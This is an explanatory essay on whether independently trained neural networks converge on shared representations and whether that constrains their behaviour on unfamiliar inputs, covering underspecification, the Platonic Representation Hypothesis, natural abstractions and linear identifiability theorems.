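# Do independently trained AI models converge on the same representations, and does that limit how differently they behave on unfamiliar inputs?

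## Equally good fits, different behaviour, and the case for convergence

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples in a dataset. The weights start at random values, and the examples usually arrive in a random order. A single number, the seed, determines both. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights, but developers mostly ignore the difference because the networks score almost equally well on test examples from the same source as the training data.

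However, equal scores do not guarantee equal behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors (trained functions from inputs to outputs) that do equally well on held-out examples from the training domain. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. This matters because the predictors need only behave alike on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn like the training data. They can behave differently on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike that data, and the training procedure provides no way to tell which predictors are good.

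An epidemic model shows how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ. In the standard equations, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average time for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that rate, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 with D = 2 days equally well. At the peak, about 15 per cent of the population is infected under the first pair and about 1.5 per cent under the second.

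Underspecification makes retrained copies of a model disagree with one another, unlike a better-known kind of failure in which every copy should have the same defect. For example, some image classifiers for skin cancer came to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-fitted classifier should use them, even when retrained with a new seed.

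### Why imitation of people raises the problem

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. People wrote most of that text, so the training amounts to imitating people, and researchers usually check its success by measuring prediction error on more text of the same kind. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that models can do equally well on this check and still behave differently on other inputs. They trained small language models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model can still obey the first by adding two b's. Whether it does so has no effect on the training or test error, because no such prompt occurs in the data. Models trained in the ordinary way matched the counts on 43.7 per cent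 of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Two variants, one given extra helpful examples and the other extra misleading ones, reached the same test error but had very different success rates.

More data closes the gap slowly, if at all, for rare inputs, even though few strings of real text are strictly impossible. Reizinger and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model can match the training distribution arbitrarily closely and still answer wrongly on long prompts that teach a task by example. Such prompts are so improbable that errors on them barely affect the average loss.

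This matters when people use a language model as a stand-in for human respondents. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to reproduce the distribution of human answers to survey questions. The match carried over to unseen questions in the same domain. Across topics, it depended on how closely the topics were related, and some of the trained models degraded in unexpected ways, such as losing creative ability. These results illustrate why a good match on familiar questions is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, but they don't separate underspecification from plain deterioration, which would require comparing several retrained copies.

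### A two-feature example

As a simpler example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the correct output is x1. In the training data the two numbers are always equal: (1, 1), (2, 2), (−3, −3) and so on. Predictors that return x1, x2 or the average of the two all make no errors on these inputs.

| Predictor | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−3, −3) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
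| x1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Average of x1 and x2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

No test set from the same source, however large, can distinguish these predictors. Any weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 with w1 + w2 = 1 also fits the training data perfectly. Its output on (1, −1) is w1 − w2, which can be any number.

The seed determines what the model returns on the input (1, −1) because it sets the initial weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because x1 equals x2 in every training example, it always changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to the same value in every run but leaves their difference unchanged. A run that begins with weights (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and returns 0.4. A run that begins at (−0.2, 0.1) ends at (0.35, 0.65) and returns −0.3.

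Real data contain many near-duplicates of this kind. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A classifier can get the labels right from either the object or the background, and we can tell which it uses only by testing it on a photograph that separates the two, such as one of a bird in a street. They conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

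D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result in genetics. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many variants, some of which are so strongly correlated that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors. They built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different variants to represent the clusters of correlated ones. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects, who resembled the training population. Their performance varied far more on non-British subjects, and how well a score did in the first group was only weakly related to how well it did in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

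### How matching representations can leave behaviour open

The example so far has been about outputs, but the hope that convergence might limit differences in behaviour depends on what happens inside networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector, or list of numbers, to each input. In practice, the vector is usually the activations in one layer of the network. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns the vector into an output.

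Comparing two networks' vectors entry by entry makes little sense, since the networks may have different numbers of units or hold the same information in a different order. Researchers therefore often compare kernels. A kernel is a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, the inner product of their two vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If two networks have the same kernel on a set of inputs, their representations of those inputs form the same geometric arrangement, apart from a rotation or reflection.

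Now suppose that many networks all store the full pair (x1, x2). Their representations, and therefore their kernels, are identical on every possible input. Their outputs can still differ, because one network's readout may return the first number, another's the second and a third's the average. On (1, −1), these readouts give 1, −1 and 0, as before.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Its formula for the readout weights of a perfectly fitted network contains an arbitrary term, which acts on directions in the representation space that no training input occupies. In the two-feature example, the training inputs all lie along the direction (1, 1), leaving (1, −1) unoccupied. Every readout that fits the data has the form (½, ½) + c·(1, −1), where c can be any number. Setting c to ½ gives x1, −½ gives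 x2, and 0 gives the average. The theorem covers all perfectly fitted networks, regardless of how training might reach them, so it shows that such differences are possible but not how common they are. Braun and colleagues also show that networks with the same outputs can have almost arbitrarily different representations. In one perfectly fitted network, the internal vectors trace the outline of an elephant when plotted. A low similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two networks behave differently.

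Two networks can also appear to share a representation because they store different features that happen to coincide on the inputs used to compare them. Suppose one network stores only x1 and another only x2. On the training inputs, where x1 = x2, both store the same number, so their kernels match exactly. For example, the entry for the pair (1, 1) and (2, 2) is 2 in both. For the pair (1, −1) and (1, 1), which includes a new input, the first network stores 1 for both inputs, so its kernel entry is 1. The second stores −1 and 1, so its entry is −1.

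Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) produced the same pattern in a simulation in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They compared the kernels of two systems that transform their inputs by fundamentally different mathematical functions. The kernels were highly correlated on a dataset of birds and bicycles, which the researchers call a mimic effect, but the correlation was low on a dataset of dogs and aeroplanes. They call this dependence on the dataset a modulation effect.

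Testing on a wider range of inputs can distinguish two features that merely coincide on the training data. If models differ only in their readouts, their representations are the same on every input, so comparing representations on more inputs won't reveal the difference. Researchers have to examine the readouts themselves, or the outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### The argument from convergence

Why, then, would anyone expect convergence to help? Huge networks trained on enormous and varied datasets are not two-weight predictors, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that as networks grow they approach a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, the range of models that training can actually produce may be much narrower than the range that fits the data. One might then hope that a model trained to imitate people will go on acting roughly as people would, even on inputs that nobody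 has tested. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Separately trained models converge on similar representations.
2. What they share fixes their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.
3. What they share is humanlike.

Equal fit alone does not establish the first premise. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can learn the same mapping on the training data with different internal representations, so they appeal to further pressures, such as a bias in training towards simple solutions. They also describe the representations they measured as similar rather than the same. The premise is therefore a matter of degree, and the remaining differences could be the ones that determine how models behave on unusual inputs.

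The two-feature example is a problem for the second premise. Even complete agreement between representations does not determine the output on (1, −1) unless something also constrains the readout, and representations that agree on familiar inputs need not agree on others. In practice, something may well constrain both the readout and the representations of unfamiliar inputs, but a similarity score on familiar inputs cannot show this.

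If the first two premises hold, separately trained models would behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. This would be useful, because we could learn something about the rest by testing one, but they could still all be wrong. In the two-feature example, if every run starts with both weights at zero, every run ends at (½, ½), and every predictor returns 0 on the input (1, −1), where the correct answer is 1. Because the predictors all agree, comparing them would not reveal the error.

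*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from asking 374 people and four language models to rate how ethical various actions were. One of the models, Centaur, had been further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. On 30 scenarios from earlier studies, the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning substantially, the correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.92.

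Schröder and colleagues stress that the models were inconsistent with one another, reacting to different rewordings and by different amounts. Still, every pair of models agreed more closely with each other than any model did with people. The highest agreement, between Llama 3.1 and Centaur, is partly an artefact, because Centaur is a retrained version of Llama 3.1. All four models are also now well behind the best available, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The kind of error is still informative. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 on a scale from −4 to 4, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the two campaigns almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81.

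## Arguments that capable models should converge

Huh and colleagues treat data as records of events in the world. A photograph records an event in pixels, and a caption records it in words. A network trained only on photographs and another trained only on captions share no training data, but both learn from records of the same events. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that, as such networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, they come to reflect the same underlying statistics: how probable events are and which of them tend to occur together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the training data.

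The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that successful networks resemble reality as well as one another. Huh and colleagues support it by measuring the similarity between existing vision and language models and by giving three reasons to expect convergence. The reasons need separate scrutiny because a sound one might also apply to inputs nobody has tested, while a similarity score covers only tested inputs.

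### More tasks, larger models and simpler fits

Each additional task or training example constrains which representations will work, so fewer work for many tasks than for a few. Huh and colleagues expect only a very small set of representations to remain with enough data, such as the whole internet and every scientific measurement.

This is a good reason to expect similar representations, but a weaker one to expect similar behaviour. Suppose the networks in the two-feature example must also learn to report both numbers, from examples in which the numbers differ. Networks that perform both tasks must store the full pair, so their representations become more alike. But the examples for the original task have not changed, so they constrain its readout no more than before. Only an example of the original task with unequal numbers, such as (1, −1) with the answer 1, would determine which readout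 is correct. A large language model uses much the same readout for all its tasks, so constraints from one may well carry over to another, though how far is an empirical question.

The argument from model size depends on there being a single best representation. Two large networks can both come close to it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and may miss it in different ways. However, underspecification gives reason to doubt that there is a single best solution. In the two-feature task, every pair of weights that sums to 1 is optimal, and even the smallest network can express all of them. A larger network can express other perfect fits too, including curved functions that return the right answer only when x1 = x2. Size alone therefore widens the range of possible behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and Huh and colleagues rely on a preference for simple fits to narrow it.

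This preference, known as simplicity bias, is the most relevant of the three causes because it affects which function a model learns when several fit the training data. Some of it comes from techniques added to training, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Networks also seem to be biased towards simple fits without these techniques, and Huh and colleagues propose that the bias strengthens as models get larger.

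Whether the bias makes networks agree depends on what counts as simple. Here are three ways to measure the complexity of the weights (w1, w2) in the two-feature task:

| Measure of complexity | Simplest perfect fits | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared weights | (½, ½) only | 0 |
| Sum of the absolute weights | Every pair between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| Number of nonzero weights | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 or −1 |

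The argument assumes that different networks are biased towards the same kind of simplicity, that one fit (or a group of fits that behave alike) is simplest in that sense, and that the bias is strong enough for training to reach it. Weight decay meets all three conditions in this example. The training examples fix the sum of the weights and the penalty shrinks their difference, so runs from every seed end near (½, ½). The networks then give the same wrong answer for (1, −1), so humanlike behaviour also requires the simplest fit to be the one people would choose.

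There is some evidence for the simplicity bias. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how each training example changes a network's response to other examples, and uses this to explain why networks learn simpler, more structured patterns faster. But two patterns can be equally simple, and the bias then does not determine which one a network learns. Huh and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence of the bias, and do not test whether it makes larger networks agree on unfamiliar inputs.

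### What a contrastive learner converges to

Huh and colleagues also mathematically derive one candidate for the shared representation. They assume an idealised world consisting of a sequence of discrete events, each of which produces an observation such as an image or a word. P(a) is the probability of observation a, and P(a, b) is the probability that two observations drawn from nearby moments are a and b.

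A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish positive pairs of observations from negative ones. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and (a, b) occurs among them with probability P(a, b). Negative pairs consist of two observations drawn independently, so (a, b) occurs among them with probability P(a)P(b). The network assigns a vector f(a) to each observation a and uses the inner product f(a)·f(b) to estimate the log odds that the pair (a, b) is positive.

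If positive and negative pairs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true odds as P(a, b) divided by P(a)P(b). A learner that does this task as well as possible therefore satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ].

The left-hand side is the network's kernel. The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Changing the mix of positive and negative training pairs only adds a constant. All learners of this type that reach the optimum therefore have the same kernel, up to a constant, even if their architectures differ.

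One technical condition is that some set of vectors must have these inner products. Not every table of numbers qualifies; for instance, no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues describe the necessary conditions as mild, but their proof covers a rather special case, in which no two different events occur together more often than chance. The result may hold more widely, since this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

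So far, the learners have all had the same kind of data. To extend the result to images and text, the derivation assumes that each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share an image or a caption. Images and captions are then just different labels for the events, so the probabilities don't change, and the table of pointwise mutual information is the same for events, images and captions.

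The image and caption tables can differ when captions omit a detail that images show. Suppose that red traffic lights, green traffic lights and stationary cars each make up 10 per cent of observations. By chance, any two of them would appear together in 1 per cent of nearby pairs. If red lights and stationary cars make up 4 per cent of pairs, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39. If green lights and stationary cars make up 1 per cent, theirs is 0. When captions read "traffic light" for both colours, that caption makes up 20 per cent of observations and appears with stationary cars in 5 per cent of pairs. Chance would give 2 per cent, so the pointwise mutual information is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The caption table therefore has the single value 0.92 where the image table has 1.39 and 0.

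Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that words may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become.

Even if the one-to-one assumption holds, the derivation does not cover unfamiliar inputs that never occur in the training distribution. Such an input has P(a) = 0, so its pointwise mutual information with anything is undefined. A trained network will still assign it some vector, but the derivation does not constrain which vector or what a readout does with it. The derivation also does not directly cover language models that predict the next word. The closest counterparts for those models are theorems about linear identifiability, the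 property that models with identical output probabilities have representations equal up to an invertible linear map.

Huh and colleagues also expect their hypothesis to hold only for systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that do not reflect reality more broadly. They also point out that researchers often want models to reason and perform as people do, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Some of the observed convergence could therefore come from developers' shared aims and hardware. That convergence would still make current models alike, but it would give no reason to expect the same of a system built with different aims or on different hardware.

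### Natural abstractions

A similar conjecture comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts with the example of a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and speeds grows until almost all detailed information is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this is a fact about the gas, so it should hold equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligent observer.

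The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same concepts. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical. The third is partly mathematical, and would ideally rest on theorems about which systems learn which concepts.

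Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove theorems about a related question: when can two agents translate their concepts into each other's? Suppose that Alice and Bob have each built a probabilistic model of the same gas, and that the models make identical predictions about the left and right parts of the container. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. Two conditions are important here:

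- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, the two parts are independent, so the left part gives no further information about the right.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the value of the latent variable.

A natural latent is a variable that can be learned from either of two parts of a system and that, once known, leaves neither part with any further information about the other. Temperature is approximately a natural latent if the two parts are not too close together. Each part reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motion in one part gives almost no information about the other.

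Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, and prove that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because any information the two parts share must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is part of that information, since it can be recovered from either part. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose the complete state of the left part as his variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of the left part alone. He could equally choose the right part, so her variable must also be a function of that part alone. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

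Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorems also bound the error. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always match. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorems then imply that, given the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about the result is at most about 0.12 bits.

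These theorems address the concern about equal fit because they show that when two models make the same predictions, some of their concepts must match. But those concepts may still differ on unfamiliar inputs, as the two-feature task shows. If x1 and x2 are the two parts of the world, their common value in the training data is an exact natural latent, because either number determines it and it determines both numbers. If Alice computes this value from x1 and Bob computes it from x2, their concepts match throughout the training data but differ on (1, −1). Redundancy, the condition that guarantees translation, also gives the agents different ways to compute the same concept, and these can give different results when the usual relationship between the parts fails.

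Temperature is less fragile than this because it can be estimated from many separate regions of the gas, so if an input disturbs one region, the others still agree. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that must handle unreliable individual inputs to track natural latents for this sort of reason. Their expectation is informal, though, and two such systems could still weigh the evidence differently when many sources conflict.

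### Objections to natural abstractions

In the most detailed critique, *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) found no theorem showing that a wide range of systems would learn the same concepts. The later results on natural latents do not supply one. They show what follows if agents use natural latents, which do not exist for every distribution. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest, plausibly but without proof, that a trained network with limited room for information would have a reason to store it.

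Jenner and colleagues also object that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes what it knows. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one system stored a concept and another stored the output of such a function applied to it, the two would contain the same information, yet nobody could translate the second into the first. So two representations can look completely unrelated even when translation between them is guaranteed to be possible in principle. Wentworth lists the question of which representations are natural as an open problem.

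The definitions also depend on how we divide the world into parts. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line whose positions are either both positive or both negative. The positions carry redundant information, because the sign of one gives the sign of the other. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy can disappear, and physicists use both descriptions. One could argue for dividing the world by location because physical influences travel locally. This is reasonable for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the corresponding parts of a text would be.

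A fourth complaint is weaker than it was in 2023, when the available theorems mostly described what happens at infinite distance, where even a gear's rotation no longer affects anything. The bounds on approximation error in the 2025 paper apply to finite cases.

Other doubts concern the link with human concepts. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader says that good abstractions being useful is a much weaker claim than their being unique, and that people with nearly identical brains develop different concepts in different cultures and professions. Another expects the concept of a tree to depend mostly on trees, but the concept of justice to depend heavily on human instincts and evolutionary history. Wentworth replies that different minds may use different natural abstractions, and that people who have never seen snow will lack a concept of it. He claims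 that the possible abstractions are well separated, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. This would explain how children learn words from a few examples. It gives much less reason to think that a model trained to imitate people would apply "justice" to a new kind of case as they would, and underspecification would matter most in such cases.

### Shared statistics or shared reality

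Some philosophical critics accept the measured convergence but dispute what it means. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that the mathematics behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is purely relational. Researchers compare networks by their kernels, and the derivation ends in a statistic about which observations occur together, so it doesn't require an ideal reality behind the data. The paper proposes an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful summaries whose members resemble each other in overlapping ways but need not all share any one feature. On this view, images and words fit together because people use them together in a physical world, and the geometry that networks share reflects human practice at one point in time, though that practice keeps changing.

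This seems to be the right reading of the derivation, and Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index for observations. The difference matters for unfamiliar inputs. If networks had recovered the processes that generate their data, they would share a basis for judging new situations, because the same processes would often be at work there. A table of co-occurrences provides no such basis. If drivers began to stop at green lights, its entries for stationary cars and traffic lights would change, although the lights would work as before.

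Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs normally trigger a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light triggers it too. The state might represent dogs, or it might represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Researchers cannot tell which from correlations alone, and matching kernels are a kind of correlation. Landau and Keren therefore think the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They favour theories on which what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. To find out what a network represents, researchers would then have to trace how its later parts use the state and how this contributes to success or failure at a task.

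## What theorems say about equal fit and equal representation

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves linear identifiability for a large family of models, meaning that if two models in the family give identical output probabilities, their final representations match up to an invertible linear map. The argument that convergence limits differences in behaviour needs the reverse implication, from representation to behaviour, which separate results address.

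### Identical probabilities

The theorem applies to networks with a particular last step. The network turns an input x, such as the beginning of a text, into a vector f(x), called the embedding. It also stores a vector g(y), called the unembedding, for each possible output y, such as a next word. Both vectors have M entries. The score, or logit, of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

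p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Here f(x) is the network's last representation and the unembeddings are the readout. Language models that predict the next word have this form, as do many image classifiers. Two networks can have quite different architectures, as long as they share M and the set of outputs.

Suppose that networks 1 and 2 give identical probabilities, and choose one output y0 as a reference. The logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y0 | x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. Therefore

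f₁(x)·(g₁(y) − g₁(y0)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(y) − g₂(y0)).

If M is 1, the embeddings are single numbers. If the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" differ by 2 in network 1 and by 4 in network 2, then f₁(x) must be twice f₂(x) for every input. For larger M, we need M such equations whose unembedding differences point in independent directions. Solving them gives f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where the matrix A does not depend on x.

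The theorem therefore requires a diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and the unembeddings must each vary in all M dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models easily have enough outputs to meet this condition. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the number of dimensions in its embeddings.

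No theorem could remove the matrix A, because we can multiply all the embeddings by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the unembeddings, which leaves the probabilities the same. A may stretch one direction a hundredfold and leave another unchanged, so two networks with identical probabilities can have different kernels and even different nearest neighbours. The theorem therefore does not predict high scores on measures that compare kernels or nearest neighbours.

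### Which inputs the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the networks give identical probabilities on every input, so it can't be used to determine whether they behave alike on unfamiliar ones.

If the probabilities match only on in-distribution inputs, f₁(x) = A f₂(x) still holds for those inputs, because the proof treats each input separately. The unembeddings do not depend on the input, so familiar inputs that satisfy the diversity condition determine the readout for all inputs, up to the same matrix A. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the training inputs left one direction unoccupied, so the readout was not fully determined. The embedding of an unfamiliar input is still undetermined, however. A network that stores only x1 and one that stores only x2 can satisfy the diversity condition and match perfectly in training, but still diverge on (1, −1).

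Reizinger and colleagues accept that a model that perfectly matched a distribution that includes every string of text would match it on every prompt. But trained models only come close, so the linear identifiability theorem is useful in practice only if something like it also holds for models that nearly match.

### Nearly identical probabilities

The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, it is the sum over outputs y of

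p₁(y | x) · log [ p₁(y | x) / p₂(y | x) ],

and Nielsen and colleagues average it over the data distribution. It is zero when the probabilities match. Standard training minimises a loss that differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant, so this is the kind of closeness that training aims for.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have embeddings that are far from any linear relationship. They construct such pairs by permuting the unembeddings and making them longer.

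Here is a small version with M = 2 and four classes. In network 1, the unembeddings of "truck", "automobile", "ship" and "horse" point east, north, west and south. Network 2 swaps "automobile" and "ship", so that "ship" points north and "automobile" points west. In both networks, every unembedding has length ρ, and every photograph's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the unembedding of its correct label.

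No linear map turns network 1's embeddings into network 2's. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but the embeddings of trucks and ships are opposite in network 1 and at right angles in network 2.

The outputs nevertheless become almost identical as ρ grows. In both networks, the correct label has a score of ρ, its two neighbours have 0 and the opposite label has −ρ. As ρ rises from 3 to 10, the correct label's probability rises from 0.907 to 0.9999 and the KL divergence falls from 0.129 to 0.0005. At ρ = 10, network 1 labels a photograph of a truck "automobile" with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and network 2 does so with a probability of about 1 in 485 million. This large ratio adds little to the KL divergence, which weights it by the output's tiny probability.

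Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of vectors and 0 if they are linearly unrelated. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the correlation never exceeded 0.001.

As a corollary, if each input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates. This follows from the same construction, since both networks give the correct label a probability close to 1.

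Such hidden differences could affect unfamiliar inputs. If the embedding of an unusual truck moved from east to north-north-east, network 1 would label it an automobile and network 2 a ship. The theorem shows only that a low loss does not rule out such pairs of networks. It does not imply that training ever produces them, or that their labels actually diverge in this way.

### What trained networks do

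To see whether training finds such pairs, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, but between the automobiles and the horses in another. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

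This shows that equal performance does not ensure similar representations, but it is not an example of the theorem, because the two networks' probabilities were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.13). Neither network was near the optimum, since giving all ten classes equal probability gives a loss of 2.30. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. Even so, the arrangement was not arbitrary, since trucks and automobiles were consistently neighbours across retrainings.

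A second experiment gives some support to the argument that larger networks converge. The researchers trained small networks to classify points on a plane by their angle, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with accuracy above 90 per cent. Wider networks had more similar output distributions and representations, with less variation between pairs. Both the networks and the task were toy examples, and the similarity was averaged over points from the training distribution.

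### Distances that do control representations

The construction works because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on log probabilities, in which improbable outputs count fully. Roughly, it rescales each output's log probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models varies. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations (0 means a match) is at most 2Mε.

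The bound is informative only if 2Mε is less than 1. With two dimensions, ε must be below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, ε must be below about 0.0001.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure called logit distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' vectors of scores. In the four-class example, the squared distance is 2ρ², which rises from 18 to 200 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, even though the KL divergence falls. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation.

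If every output always has a probability of at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000.

The follow-up also tested this by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified pictures of birds into 33 species, and their embeddings also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from a teacher's embedding 92 per cent of the time. Students that minimised KL divergence identified the species slightly better than the teachers did, but the classifier's accuracy on their embeddings was 6 per cent, against 3 per cent for guessing. For students that matched the teachers'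 scores, its accuracy was 75 or 72 per cent, depending on the exact loss.

Imitation here preserved the answers but lost a human concept behind them. The students that matched scores also ended up closer to the teachers in KL divergence than the other students did, so the others may have lost the attributes partly because their training was less successful, and not only because KL divergence ignores improbable outputs. The experiments did not include language models.

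None of these distances measures how differently models behave on unfamiliar inputs. The logit distance accounts for improbable outputs, but it is an average over the data distribution, so improbable inputs have almost no influence on it.

### Assumptions that restore convergence

The results so far concern only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends them to earlier layers by assuming that the later layers nearly preserve distances. If two networks have identical outputs, and their later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then their earlier representations match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). Even a distortion of 1 per cent makes the square root 0.14, so the later layers must preserve distances almost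 exactly for the error bound to be small.

Nelson and colleagues measure error by its largest value over all inputs that can occur, so rare inputs count as much as common ones. But their theorem requires training to reach the exact optimum with unlimited data, and it doesn't cover inputs with zero probability. They also distinguish consistency between training runs from recovering the factors that generated the data, which requires further assumptions about the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws the same distinction. The linear identifiability theorem concerns only consistency between models, so it doesn't show that what they share is humanlike.

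Another possible assumption is that the task is hard and the networks have little spare capacity. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, measure a task's difficulty by the fewest units a layer needs to solve it. They study common types of unit, including the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its response has a kink at zero, which an invertible linear map cannot remove. If linear maps relate two networks both before and after a layer of such units, the kinks must coincide, so individual units must match too. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 of them match units in the other network.

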